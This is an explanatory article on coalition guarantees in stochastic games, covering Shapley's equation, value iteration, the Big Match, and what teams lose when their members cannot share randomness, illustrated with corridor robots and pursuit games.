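# What Coalitions of Learning Agents Can Guarantee in Stochastic Games, and What It Means for Safety

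## What is a stochastic game, and what counts as a guarantee?

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act in a shared world over many steps. What each of them gets, and what situation they face next, depends on what they all do and partly on chance. The model is used in economics, biology, operations research and computer science, where it is often called a Markov game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two simpler models as special cases. A stochastic game with only one decision-maker is a Markov decision process, the standard model for reinforcement learning (programs that improve their behaviour by trial and error). One with several decision-makers but only one situation is a repeated game, in which they play the same game over and over.

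### The pieces of the game

Suppose a hospital corridor is one robot wide, with a bay halfway along where a robot can pull over. Two of the pharmacy's robots carry medicines east, and one of the kitchen's carries meals west.

The robots are the agents (called "players" in game theory). The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, which here means where each robot is and whether it has a load. In every state, each agent has a set of actions, such as advancing, waiting or pulling over. All the agents choose at the same moment, knowing the state but not each other's choices. For every state and every combination of actions, transition probabilities give the chance of each state that could follow. For example, if a pharmacy robot and the kitchen robot both advance on the same square, there might be a 90% chance that they jam and a 10% chance that the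 pharmacy robot gets through. These chances don't depend on how the robots got there, and the word "Markov" refers to this lack of memory.

Each agent also receives a reward at every step, a number that depends on the state and on everyone's actions. A robot might get 1 for a delivery, −5 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The pharmacy's robots might share one reward, while the kitchen robot's reward might rise whenever theirs falls, or be mostly unrelated to theirs. If two agents' rewards always add up to zero, the game is zero-sum.

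The last piece is the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. An agent tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ at 0.9, a delivery ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a delivery now. This discounting can be read as impatience or, as Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) point out in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, as a chance that the game stops after each step. At 0.9 that chance is 10%, so the robots' shift would last ten steps on average. Under either reading, if no single reward is larger than M, the total stays finite and cannot exceed M/(1 − γ), which here is ten times M.

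### Shapley in 1953, Littman in 1994

Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the model. His version was narrower than the corridor. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, Shapley studied two players with exactly opposed interests, finitely many states and actions, and some chance of the game ending at every step, whatever the players did. He proved that each player has a best result it can secure against any opponent, and he gave a procedure for calculating it. In 1964, Fink and Takahashi independently extended part of the theory to any number of players with any mixture of goals.

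Reinforcement learning researchers took up the model three decades later. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman objected that the field's usual mathematics allowed only one adaptive agent and treated all others as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman traced the idea to "sumo", a video game his mentor had designed. Q-learning, then a new algorithm, estimates how good each action is in each state and picks the best one, which makes a sumo player who uses it easy to anticipate. Littman needed a theory in which acting at random could be right, and found it in game theory.

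Littman learned only later that his model already had a better-known name, the stochastic game, and that Shapley's results on it (1953) were older than Markov decision processes (1957), which are a special case. Littman's paper dealt with two agents who have opposed goals, and he expected to have something to say about other games by the next deadline. In his retrospective, he doubts that anyone can meaningfully solve those other games.

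### Strategies, coalitions and equilibrium

A strategy, or policy in reinforcement learning, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state. For example, a kitchen robot follows a stationary strategy if it pulls over with probability 0.8 whenever it meets a pharmacy robot at the bay. Other strategies depend on the past, such as giving way only to robots that gave way last time. In Shapley's two-player games, stationary strategies are enough to secure the best guaranteed result. When players have mixed motives, however, Garrido-Merchán notes that strategies with memory can sustain cooperation where stationary ones cannot.

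A coalition is any group of agents who choose their strategies together, from one agent up to all of them, and its complement is everyone else. If the pharmacy's two robots form a coalition, the kitchen's robot is the complement. The simplest measure of a coalition's success is the sum of its members' expected rewards. A counter-strategy is one that an agent or group chooses against a particular opposing strategy, either to minimize the opponents' rewards or to maximize its own, which amount to the same thing in a zero-sum game.

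A set of strategies, one per agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no single agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) credits Fink with the proof that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many agents, states and actions has an equilibrium in stationary strategies. A game may have many equilibria, and the agents' rewards may differ greatly between them.

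Finding one by trial and error is a separate problem. Suppose the kitchen robot pulls over with a fixed probability of 80%. A pharmacy robot can then treat that probability as a feature of the corridor, like a slippery patch of floor. Garrido-Merchán states the exact result that an agent whose companions all have fixed stationary strategies faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and that the best strategy in that process is its best reply to them. Single-agent methods therefore apply, along with their convergence proofs.

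If the kitchen robot learns too, the 80% changes over time, and it may change because the pharmacy robot has grown bolder. What the pharmacy robot learned yesterday is then out of date, partly because of its own learning. The convergence proofs no longer apply, because they assume that the environment doesn't change. More data does not solve this, since old data becomes outdated as fast as the other agents change.

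### What a coalition can guarantee

Suppose the pharmacy's robots have to settle on a strategy without knowing what the kitchen's robot will do. A harsh way to score a strategy is to show it to the complement and let the complement reply with the most damaging counter-strategy available. The best score that any strategy of the coalition can achieve on these terms is the coalition's maxmin value, or guarantee:

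$$\text{maxmin} = \max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\tau}\; u(\sigma,\tau)$$

Here σ runs over the coalition's strategies, τ over the complement's, and u is the coalition's expected result. The coalition commits to its strategy first, and the complement knows the strategy's probabilities but can't predict the random draws. The formula doesn't include the complement's own goals, so the guarantee treats the kitchen's robot as if its goal were to obstruct the pharmacy, even if its only goal is to deliver soup.

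Reverse the order and the result is the minmax value. The complement commits first, and the coalition picks its best reply:

$$\text{minmax} = \min_{\tau}\,\max_{\sigma}\; u(\sigma,\tau)$$

The coalition's minmax is the lowest result to which the complement can hold it, and it is never below the maxmin. Suppose each side plays the best strategy it could commit to first. The coalition's strategy secures at least its maxmin whatever the complement does, and the complement's strategy holds the coalition to at most its minmax.

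Matching pennies shows how far apart the two can be. Two agents simultaneously choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices agree, and the other agent wins if they differ. A win scores 1 and a loss scores 0. In this example, the matcher commits to a strategy first.

| The matcher's commitment | Most damaging reply | The matcher's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always tails | 0 |
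| Heads 70% of the time | Always tails | 0.3 |
| Heads 50% of the time | Makes no difference | 0.5 |

A fixed action guarantees nothing. Tossing a fair coin guarantees an average of half, more than any other strategy does. (Garrido-Merchán scores a loss as −1, so the same guarantee becomes 0.) A matcher who tosses a fair coin can still lose ten rounds in a row.

If neither side may randomise, the maxmin is 0 and the minmax is 1, since whoever moves second wins. If both may randomise, the maxmin and minmax are both one half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, covers all two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions. It shows that as long as both sides may randomise, the most that one side can guarantee itself equals the least to which the other can hold it. Game theorists call this number the value of the game. A player with an optimal strategy could therefore reveal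 it before the other side chooses and be no worse off. Shapley extended this result from a single contest to a stochastic game.

To apply the theorem to a coalition, we treat the coalition as one player and all the other agents as a second player whose reward is the negative of the coalition's. This is valid only if the members of each side can coordinate their random choices using a random signal that they see and their opponents don't.

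Matching pennies turns up inside larger games. Littman's test bed was a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid, where a defender blocks an attacker by standing on the square the attacker wants to enter. In some positions, a clever defender can block any fixed choice forever, but an attacker who chooses at random between standing still and moving past is sure to find an opening eventually.

### Guarantee, equilibrium and track record

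It is easy to confuse three things: what a coalition can guarantee, what it will get in equilibrium, and what it gets on average against partners it knows. The guarantee and the equilibrium payoff are equal in two-player zero-sum games, which probably explains some of the confusion, but they can differ in other games.

Game theorists often illustrate this with a couple choosing between the opera and a football match. Each gets nothing if they end up in different places. At the opera she gets 2 and he gets 1, and at the football the payoffs are reversed. Garrido-Merchán calculates her payoff in each of the game's three equilibria. She gets 2 if both always choose the opera, 1 if both always choose the football, and 2/3 on average if both randomise in the right proportions. She can also guarantee herself an average of 2/3, whatever he does, by choosing the opera one time in three. In the randomised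 equilibrium she chooses it two times in three, which guarantees her only 1/3, and the other 1/3 depends on him playing his part of the equilibrium.

A single agent never gets less in equilibrium than its guarantee, because it could always switch to the strategy that secures the guarantee. A coalition, however, can get less. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the other with 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, for a total of 2. Yet the pair can guarantee itself a total of 6 by cooperating, since there are no agents outside the coalition to lower its payoff. Equilibrium rules out only the gains one agent could make by acting alone, so two agents may still be able to gain by changing their strategies together.

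An average against familiar partners can mislead more badly, because it depends on the partners as well as the agent's own strategy. Garrido-Merchán gives a zero-sum game that alternates between two states, with γ = 0.9. Starting from the first state, the row agent can guarantee itself 4.737. One row strategy earns 6.711 against a particular opponent with a fixed strategy, which looks like an improvement. But the same row strategy earns −1.26 against an opponent that picks the most damaging action in each state.

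Littman found the same thing by experiment. He trained two soccer players with ordinary Q-learning, one against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a copy of the same learner. They won 99.4% and 99.5% of their games against a random opponent. He then froze each player's strategy and trained a challenger to beat it. Neither player won a game against its challenger. Q-learning had produced players that always made the same move in the same position, and in this game every such attack has a perfect defence. Players trained with minimax-Q, a worst-case version of the algorithm, also lost to their challengers more often than they won, but they still won more than a third of their games. The experiment is tiny by present standards, but the explanation doesn't depend on its size.

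The guarantee matters most for safety because it is the only one of these figures that still holds when the other agents turn out to be strangers, attackers, or old partners that have since learned something new. But it holds only within the model, so the coalition has no guarantee against an action or state that the designers left out.

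## How is the most a coalition can guarantee calculated?

The calculation treats the coalition as one player and the complement as a second player with the opposite reward. Each player picks all its agents' actions at once. In the hospital corridor, where each robot can advance, wait or pull over, the pharmacy's pair has nine joint actions (for example, one robot advances while the other waits) and the kitchen's robot has three. The states and transition probabilities stay the same. The pharmacy player's reward is the sum of its two robots' rewards.

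*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) builds a game like this for every coalition. It scores each coalition by its reward minus the complement's in order to measure threats, but calculating a guarantee requires only the coalition's own reward.

### Shapley's equation

If the game lasted only one step, the coalition's guarantee would be the value of a zero-sum game, which exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The table for this game lists the coalition's reward, with a row for each of the coalition's joint actions and a column for each of the complement's.

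In a longer game, an action that pays badly now may lead somewhere good. Shapley's solution was to write the future into the table. Suppose the coalition already knew V(s′), its guarantee from each possible next state s′. Then the entry for the coalition's joint action a and the complement's joint action b in state s would be

$$Q(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s')$$

and the guarantee from s would be the value of the table with those entries:

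$$V(s) = \max_{x}\,\min_{b}\; \sum_{a} x(a)\, Q(s,a,b)$$

Here r is the coalition's reward, P gives the transition probabilities, and x ranges over all probability distributions over the coalition's joint actions. The minimum needs to cover only the complement's pure actions because, once x is fixed, no mixture of them hurts the coalition more than the worst pure action does.

*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives the short proof. The coalition can play the best mix for the current table and then play optimally from whatever state comes next, which secures at least the right-hand side. The complement can do the same and hold the coalition to no more than that. Neither side needs to remember past play, because after each step the rest of the game is the same game starting from a new state, however the agents got there. The best mixes for all the states therefore form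 a stationary strategy.

### Why repeated updating works

The equation has V on both sides, so V can't be calculated directly from it. The usual method is value iteration, which starts with a guess for V (zero everywhere will do), works out the right-hand side in every state, and uses the results as the next guess.

To see why this converges, suppose γ is 0.9 and two guesses differ by at most 1 in any state. Averaging over next states can't increase the difference, and discounting multiplies it by 0.9, so corresponding table entries differ by at most 0.9. The value of a table can't change by more than its entries do, so the updated guesses also differ by at most 0.9 in any state. Updating leaves the true V unchanged, so the largest difference between any other guess and V shrinks by at least 10% each round, and the guess converges to V. The equation has only one solution, because updating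 would have to leave two solutions unchanged and also bring them closer together, which is impossible.

Cutting the error to a thousandth of its initial size takes at most 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 688 at γ = 0.99. If the first guess is zero, the guess after k rounds equals what the coalition could guarantee if the game stopped after k steps.

### An example with three agents

Agents 1 and 2 form a coalition against agent 3. All three agents pick left or right at the same time. If all three picks match, the coalition earns 1 and they play again. Otherwise, it earns 0 and the game ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and agents 1 and 2 can both see a coin that agent 3 can't.

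Only one state matters, since nothing happens once the game is over. Its table is:

| The coalition's joint action | Agent 3 picks left | Agent 3 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 1 + 0.9V | 0 |
| Both right | 0 | 1 + 0.9V |
| One left, one right | 0 | 0 |

Splitting up never pays. Any fixed choice guarantees nothing either, because agent 3 can pick the opposite. The best the coalition can do is let the coin decide between "both left" and "both right", which gives an even chance of a match whatever agent 3 does. (Two separate coins would often disagree with each other, and the guarantee would be lower.) Shapley's equation becomes

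$$V = 0.5\,(1 + 0.9V)$$

so V = 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909. Agent 3 can hold the coalition to exactly this by tossing a fair coin of its own.

Value iteration gets there quickly:

| Round | Guess | Distance from 0.909 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.409 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.826 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.872 | 0.037 |

Each round leaves 45% of the previous round's error, well below the general bound of 90%, because the game here also has a 50% chance of ending at every step.

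### What it costs

In most games nobody can spot the best mix by eye. Finding it is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which fast software exists. The unknowns are the probabilities x(a) and the amount v that they guarantee:

$$\text{maximise } v \;\text{ subject to }\; \sum_a x(a)\,Q(s,a,b) \ge v \;\text{ for every } b, \quad \sum_a x(a) = 1, \quad x(a) \ge 0$$

For the pharmacy's pair, that means nine probabilities and three inequalities, one for each thing the kitchen's robot might do. If the corridor has ten places to stand and each robot may or may not have a load, each robot is in one of 20 situations, so the three robots together have at most 8,000 states. Sixty-six rounds then require solving at most 528,000 of these small programmes, which an ordinary computer can handle.

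The calculation grows quickly as robots are added. Six pharmacy robots have 729 joint actions, and twelve have 531,441. The number of states grows too, and twelve robots in that corridor could be in about four quadrillion different arrangements. The difficulty therefore comes almost entirely from the size and number of the tables, rather than from solving any one of them.

Finding every coalition's guarantee requires solving a separate game for each one. With n agents, there are 2ⁿ − 2 coalitions that have at least one member and one opponent, or 6 for three agents and more than a million for twenty. (The coalition of all agents has no opponent, so its problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.) Chen and colleagues need only certain averages over coalitions, which they estimate from a random sample whose size grows roughly with n². This sampling doesn't provide the guarantee of a particular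 coalition outside the sample.

Attia and Oliu-Barton found a formula that avoids the iteration. If both sides use deterministic stationary strategies, the coalition's expected total is a ratio N/D of two determinants. For any trial number z, a table can be made with the entry N − zD for each pair of such strategies. The guarantee is the one z at which the value of this table is zero. In the three-agent game, matching forever earns 1/(1 − 0.9), so N is 1, D is 0.1, and the entry is 1 − 0.1z. A mismatch earns nothing, so N is 0, D is 1, and the entry is −z. A coin toss between "both left" and "both right" gives an average of (1 − 1.1z)/2, which is zero when z is 0.909, as before. But the table needs a row for every deterministic stationary strategy the coalition has. The pharmacy's pair, with nine joint actions in each of 8,000 states, would need 9 to the power of 8,000 rows.

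### Long-run averages and the Big Match

A discount factor of 0.9 gives almost no weight to rewards after the fiftieth step, so average reward per step may be the better measure for robots that will share a corridor for years.

Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ turns it into a kind of average per step, so the two can be compared. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that these discounted guarantees converge to a limit as γ approaches 1, and that the guaranteed averages over n steps converge to the same limit as n grows. But each guarantee has its own strategy, designed for a known discount factor or number of steps. These results don't establish whether a single strategy can come close to the limit over every sufficiently long run. Renault calls the number that both sides can secure with such strategies the uniform value.

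It isn't obvious that such a strategy exists. The standard illustration is the Big Match, a small game that Gillette introduced in 1957. At each step the coalition either waits or permanently stops, while the complement picks left or right.

| | Complement picks left | Complement picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition stops | 1 at every step from now on | 0 at every step from now on |
| Coalition waits | 0 now, and play continues | 1 now, and play continues |

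The coalition wants to stop at a moment when the complement picks left. If the discount factor or the length of the game is known, the coalition can guarantee one half per step, and no more, because the complement can toss a fair coin every time. In the discounted game, the coalition's optimal strategy is to stop at each step with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1 in 11 when γ is 0.9, 1 in 101 when it is 0.99, and 1 in 1,001 when it is 0.999. A more patient coalition should therefore stop less often. In the limit it never stops, and it gets nothing if the complement always picks left.

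No other stationary strategy does better in the long run. If the coalition stops with any fixed probability above zero in each round, the complement can pick right forever. The coalition then gets 1 per round until it stops, which it eventually will, and 0 from then on.

Adding a step counter doesn't help the coalition. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) calls a strategy Markov if a step counter is its only memory, so in the Big Match such a strategy is a schedule of stopping probabilities. If the schedule makes stopping certain eventually, the complement again picks right forever. If it doesn't, then after some step the coalition will almost certainly never stop. The complement picks right until that step and left afterwards, which keeps the coalition's long-run average close to zero.

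### A strategy that keeps count

Blackwell and Ferguson found a way out in 1968. Their coalition keeps count of how many more times the complement has picked right than left. Call this number m. The coalition also chooses a whole number M in advance, and at each step it stops with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m + M + 1)^2}$$

With M = 9, the coalition starts with a 1 in 100 probability of stopping. If the complement has picked right ten more times than left, the coalition has been earning well, and the probability drops to 1 in 400. If the complement has picked left nine more times than right, the coalition stops for certain.

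A complement that always picks left is thus caught by the tenth step. One that always picks right runs into falling probabilities, and the coalition has a 90% chance of never stopping at all and earning 1 forever. A cleverer mixture can do more damage, but only up to a point. Renault proves that over any number of steps T, whatever the complement does, the coalition's expected average is at least

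$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)} - \frac{M}{2T}$$

For M = 9 this approaches 0.45, and for M = 99 it approaches 0.495. With a larger M, the limit is closer to one half but takes longer to approach.

The main step of the proof shows that the bound is the same whether the complement picks left or right. When M = 9, the bound is 0.45. If the complement picks left, there is a 1% chance that the coalition stops and wins. Otherwise it carries on as if it had started with M = 8, where the bound is 0.444. The average is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.444, which is 0.45. If the complement picks right, there is a 1% chance that the coalition stops and loses. Otherwise it carries on as if it had started with M = 10, where the bound is 0.4545. The average is 0.99 × 0.4545, which is also 0.45. The squares in the formula make these two averages equal, so the complement gains nothing from any pattern of lefts and rights.

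### The Mertens–Neyman theorem

In 1981, Mertens and Neyman proved that a uniform value always exists in a zero-sum stochastic game, provided the numbers of states and actions are finite. As Mertens and Neyman (1982) explain in *Stochastic games have a value*, this means that for any margin, however small, each side has a strategy that secures the value to within that margin, on average, over every run longer than some fixed number of steps. The strategy works from every starting state and against every strategy of the other side. Earlier proofs covered only special classes of game. Mertens and Neyman describe the Big Match strategy as basic to the later generalisations.

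Their own strategy, in the version that Renault presents, also keeps a running balance. At each step the coalition adds the reward it just received, subtracts the per-step value of the current state, and adds a small allowance. It never lets the balance fall below its opening level. The balance determines a fictitious discount factor, and at the next step the coalition plays the stationary strategy that is optimal for that factor. The coalition therefore becomes more patient after good results and less patient after bad ones. In the Big Match, less patience means a higher chance of stopping, the pattern Blackwell and Ferguson had found.

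The theorem has conditions that a practical system might not meet. Attia and Oliu-Barton note that it requires the players to observe the reward at each stage, whereas in a discounted game it doesn't matter whether they observe past actions. The theorem also requires a finite number of states. *Random Zero-Sum Dynamic Games on Infinite Directed Graphs* describes positive results on long-run values as scarce when the number of states is infinite. Proving that the value exists also doesn't make it easy to compute. In 2019, Attia and Oliu-Barton listed as a famous open problem whether there is a polynomial-time method, one whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the game.

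### Learners without memory

Many multi-agent reinforcement learning methods search only among stationary strategies. When rewards are discounted, this restriction does not reduce what a coalition can guarantee. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) uses it because neither side can benefit from using the history.

A learner trained with discounting can fail when someone relies on it for much longer than the discount factor allows for. Suppose a learner trained on the Big Match at γ = 0.99 finds the optimal strategy, which is to stop with probability 1/101 at each step. Against a complement that always picks right, it earns 1 per step for about a hundred steps on average and then 0 forever. Its discounted average is exactly one half per step, so the measure used in training doesn't reveal the problem, but its plain average over 10,000 steps is about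 0.01. Training at γ = 0.999 only postpones the drop to 0 until around the thousandth step.

Memory is not essential in every game. According to *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025), stationary strategies are nearly optimal in the long run if the game has perfect information (roughly, agents move in turn and see each other's moves) or is irreducible, meaning that play keeps returning to every state. Memory can therefore be essential only in games that combine simultaneous choices with changes that may be permanent. Some learning theory rules out permanent changes by assumption. For example, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) evaluates two learners by the stationary strategies they use in each round, and assumes that every state stays reachable whatever stationary strategies they use. The Big Match violates this assumption,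 as would a corridor in which a robot can break down permanently.

The obvious remedy is to give the learner memory. If the learner observes the count of rights and lefts, Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy becomes memoryless in the enlarged game, although that game has infinitely many states. The memory need not be large. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* cites a strategy for the Big Match by Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký whose number of memory states, up to step n, grows only as a power of log n. But the strategy depends on hiding the memory from the opponent, which is a serious weakness if the opponent can inspect the learner or run a copy of it.

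### What the number assumes

All these calculations need the rewards and transition probabilities as inputs, and errors in them add up over time. If every table entry is wrong by up to δ, the guarantee can be wrong by δ/(1 − γ). An error of 0.01 per step can become 0.1 when γ is 0.9, and 1 when γ is 0.99. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes planning, where the model is known, from learning, where an agent has only samples of play, and describes mixing up the two as the most common confusion in the area.

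The calculation also assumes that the coalition acts as a single agent. Garrido-Merchán accepts this for a central planner but not for agents who learn independently. Merging the agents preserves the best achievable value, but it ignores that when several joint actions are equally good, each agent may choose its part of a different one. In the three-agent game, "both left" and "both right" are equally good. Agents 1 and 2 get 0.909 only if they pick the same one every time, without letting agent 3 predict which.

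Finally, the calculation assumes that the complement is, in the words of Chen and colleagues, "perfectly hostile and coordinated". Real opponents are often neither. If the kitchen's robot is merely busy, or a group of opponents can't agree on a plan, the pharmacy's pair still gets at least its guarantee, and perhaps much more. But if the assumptions about the game or the coalition's own coordination are wrong, the pair may get less than the calculated figure, even when the complement isn't hostile.

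## What does a coalition lose if its members cannot randomise together?

In the three-agent game, the guarantee of 0.909 depends on a coin that agents 1 and 2 can see and agent 3 can't. Without it, each of them can still randomise, but only alone. If agent 1 picks left with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, their joint actions have these probabilities:

| | Agent 2 picks left | Agent 2 picks right |
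|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks left | pq | p(1 − q) |
| Agent 1 picks right | (1 − p)q | (1 − p)(1 − q) |

A merged coalition could assign any probabilities to the four pairs of moves, and its best mix was half "both left" and half "both right". Two agents who randomise independently can't produce that mix. They are certain to choose the same side only if both always pick left or both always pick right, and then agent 3 can predict their choice. Treating a coalition as one agent therefore assumes that its members share a source of randomness.

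The source of randomness must also be private. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) gives a short argument for this. Suppose agent 3 also sees the coalition's coin and plays its best reply to each side. Heads then gives the coalition one expected result, and tails gives another. The coalition could do at least as well by ignoring the coin and always playing its strategy for the side with the better result. A public signal therefore adds nothing to what the coalition can guarantee.

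### Two coins instead of one

Agent 3 knows p and q, so it picks the side on which a match is less likely. The chance of a match is then the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). If both members flip fair coins, each product is one quarter.

No other pair of biases does better. Multiplying the two numbers gives p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can exceed 1/4, so the product can't exceed 1/16, and the smaller of the two numbers can't exceed 1/4. Shapley's equation for the game becomes

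$$V = 0.25\,(1 + 0.9V)$$

so V = 0.25/0.775, or about 0.323. In a single round, losing the shared coin halves the guarantee. Over the whole game the guarantee falls by almost two thirds, because a match also keeps the game going. Memory doesn't help, since agent 3 has seen every past action that agents 1 and 2 could use to coordinate.

### The sliding door

The loss can be larger still. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two robots have to push an object through a sliding door. At each step, each robot pushes left or right while an adversary opens one side of the door. If both push towards the open side, the object goes through. If both push towards the closed side, it stays put and they try again. If they push in different directions, it breaks.

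With a shared coin, the robots always push the same way. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 and never breaks the object, so they eventually get it through with probability 1. With two separate fair coins, each attempt has a 1/4 chance of success, a 1/4 chance of leaving them to try again and a 1/2 chance of breaking the object. Breakage is twice as likely as success, so they eventually succeed with probability 1/3.

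Other biases can't improve on this. The two ways of pushing apart have probabilities p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q, and their sum is at least twice the square root of their product. That product equals pq times (1 − p)(1 − q), the chances of pushing together to each side. The risk of breakage is therefore at least twice the smaller of those two chances, and the adversary can always open the side with the smaller chance.

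### Who commits first

Von Neumann's theorem implies that the order in which players commit doesn't matter, but it fails for a team whose members randomise separately. If agent 3 has to commit first, agents 1 and 2 can both pick whichever side agent 3 favours, without needing to randomise. Agent 3's best defence is to choose a side by flipping a fair coin, which limits them to 0.909.

| | Maxmin, shared coin | Maxmin, separate coins | Minmax |
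|---|---|---|---|
| One round of the matching game | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The repeated matching game | 0.909 | 0.323 | 0.909 |
| The sliding door | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) proves the figures for one round. The same pattern holds for any team that faces a single opponent. A best reply to a known strategy never needs randomness, so the minmax is the same with or without a shared coin. With a shared coin, the maxmin equals the minmax. When the members randomise independently, the gap between the maxmin and the minmax is therefore exactly what the team loses.

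Brice and colleagues point out that opponents who already know the team's strategy can act as one without a shared coin, because a fixed plan is enough to do the most damage. The maxmin is therefore the relevant value for a team whose opponents can study it before they act, and the minmax for a team that can study its opponents before it acts.

### Why the calculation gets harder

For a merged coalition, finding the best mix was a linear programme. With separate members, each joint probability is a product of individual ones, so the condition for every action b of the complement becomes

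$$\sum_{a_1,a_2} x_1(a_1)\,x_2(a_2)\,Q(s,a_1,a_2,b) \ge v$$

The unknowns now multiply each other, so methods for linear programmes no longer apply. *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) showed that the answer can be irrational. Suppose the matching game lasts one round and a match on the right pays 2 instead of 1. The coalition's best guarantee is then 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343, with separate coins and 2/3 with a shared coin.

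Brice and colleagues study games in which a team tries to reach a target state, as in the sliding door. They prove that value iteration still converges to the team's guarantee if each round finds the best separate mixes. They also prove that a team that can guarantee success with more than a given probability, or with probability 1, can do so with stationary strategies.

Memory can become useful if the opponent has none. In another of their examples, one team member can delay while both watch the opponent choose a or b. The team wins if both members later match the opponent's choice in the same round. Stationary strategies guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning, but the members can guarantee 1/2 by agreeing to copy the opponent's previous choice. That random choice serves as their shared coin, which works only because this opponent can't react to the past.

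Deciding whether a team can succeed with more than a given probability belongs to the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems that can be reduced to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Brice and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard (at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast method), even with three states and two team members against one opponent. Deciding whether the team can succeed with probability 1 is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution can be checked quickly. With shared randomness, this second problem can be solved quickly.

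The hardness proof resembles questioning two witnesses in separate rooms. It starts from the standard hard problem of deciding whether a network of people contains k people who all know each other. Two teammates claim that such a group exists and number its people from 1 to k. At each step, each teammate names a number and a person, while the opponent picks two numbers to check. If the teammates' numbers differ from the opponent's, everyone tries again. If they match, the teammates must have named the same person if their own two numbers are the same, and two people who know each other if those numbers are different.

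If the group exists, the members can memorise it and win with probability 1, but otherwise they can't guarantee a probability above 3/4. A method for calculating the team's guarantee would therefore also determine whether the group exists. The test would not work with shared randomness, because the members could pick a new pair of acquaintances at every step and never contradict each other.

### How much teams lose in tests

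Brice and colleagues compared separate and shared randomness in three kinds of game, with a limit of ten minutes per calculation. For separate randomness, the method that writes the whole game as one set of polynomial inequalities ran out of time in every case. Value iteration with a fast approximate optimiser finished every case within 11 seconds. The optimiser may return a mix that is only locally the best, so its figures can be too low but not too high. The table gives the chance of success in four of the games.

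| Task | Separate randomness | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents meet while avoiding a pursuer | 0.296 | 0.999 |
| Three agents meet while avoiding a pursuer | 0.173 | 0.999 |
| Two robots reach their targets in adverse wind | 0.293 | 0.324 |
| Two sensors send 12 packets past a jammer | 0.024 | 0.032 |

The difference in the last row comes from the optimiser. Suppose one sensor waits while the other sends its packets, choosing one of the four channels at random for each. Every packet then has a 3/4 chance of avoiding the jammer, and all twelve get through with probability 0.75¹², which is 0.032. The sensors lose nothing by randomising separately because they can take turns, while the agents who have to meet lose most of their chance of success because they must do the same unpredictable thing at the same time.

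In each of seven pursuit games, if the team could succeed with probability 1 using one kind of randomness, it could also do so using the other, so the sliding door isn't typical in this respect.

### An assumption hidden in the logics

Formal logics such as ATL and its probabilistic version PATL express what a coalition can achieve over time. Brice and colleagues found that the proofs about PATL assume shared randomness, "perhaps inadvertently", although its definition does not, and that later work repeated the confusion. PRISM-games, the best-known checking tool, treats a coalition as a single player. It would therefore give a success probability of 1 for the two robots at the door, even if they had no way to randomise together.

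Individually Randomised ATL (IRATL) is a logic that labels each claim about a coalition as "shared" or "independent", depending on whether its members randomise together or separately. In the sliding-door example, the robots can reach the goal with probability 1 if they share a coin, and with probability above 0.3 if they randomise independently. Both claims are true, and neither implies that the robots actually have a shared coin.

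IRATL can't yet settle every safety claim. If a team can avoid a bad state with certainty, it can do so with fixed actions, since every action it might take must already be safe. Its members therefore lose nothing by randomising separately. But for a claim such as "the team avoids a collision with at least 99% probability", Brice and colleagues leave open whether any general method exists. The usual approach is to work out what the opponent can guarantee instead, which works only when maxmin and minmax are equal.

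### Team-maxmin equilibrium

Game theorists had studied the one-round version of the problem long before. In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997), von Stengel and Koller considered a team whose members all receive the same payoff and randomise separately against one adversary. The team-maxmin strategies are the separate mixed strategies that guarantee the team the highest expected payoff. According to *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024), von Stengel and Koller showed that such strategies exist and can form part of a Nash equilibrium. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to a wider class of games with infinitely many strategies.

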